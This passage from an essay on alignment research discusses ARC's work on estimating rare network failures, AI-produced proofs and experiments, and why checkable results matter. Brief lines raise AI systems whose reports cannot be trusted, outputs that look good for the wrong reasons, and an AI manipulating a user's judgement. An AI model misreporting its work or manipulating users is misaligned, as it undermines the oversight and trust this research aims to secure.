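This work joins the two styles. The principle is stated with quantifiers, like a theorem, while the algorithm expands around a Gaussian and is valid only in a certain regime. Wu and colleagues can estimate the probability of an event that happens on two inputs in a million, but their guarantee is an average over random networks. A developer comparing two trained networks needs it to hold for those two. If ARC could extend the method that far, developers could compare how often each network fails on a stated distribution, which would answer their question better than test scores can.

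### Cheap proofs and experiments

AI systems now do some of the work that both styles require. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI says that results without such proofs could contain errors, and independent mathematicians have not verified the collection. Earlier that year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #178*, Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about polynomial maps from 1939.

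If proofs and experiments become easy to produce, choosing what to prove or measure should become the scarcer skill. ARC's history supports this. It introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but says it found the details that made the method beat sampling only after it made beating sampling the goal. Easier proofs also don't help where nobody has stated a conjecture. ARC would like to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, and *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has stated this as a well-defined mathematical claim. The Jacobian conjecture, by contrast, had an exact statement for AI systems to attack, and a counterexample can be checked by doing a calculation and confirming that two inputs give the same output.

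The contest supplies evidence both for and against people's advantage in choosing questions. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) discloses that he directed the research and reviewed the results, while Anthropic's model Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the report. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects AI systems to start automating AI research as they have automated mathematics. If he is right, people's advantage may not last long.

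The capacity to check results may be even scarcer. A researcher who tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5 per cent threshold will get about 50 false positives. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone has to read the formal statement and decide whether it captures what people meant, which is the problem of True Names again. Still, readers can accept a checked proof without trusting its author, whereas they have to trust an AI system's experimental report unless someone repeats the work. This gives exact definitions a new advantage if the researchers are AI systems whose alignment is in doubt.

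The ARC essay describes the question of what to align a system to as the most neglected part of the group's agenda. Its author favours an AI that acts on the user's present preferences and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. The AI must make things better by that later judgement without manipulating it. The essay treats distinguishing improvement from manipulation as a technical problem, which ARC has barely started to work on.
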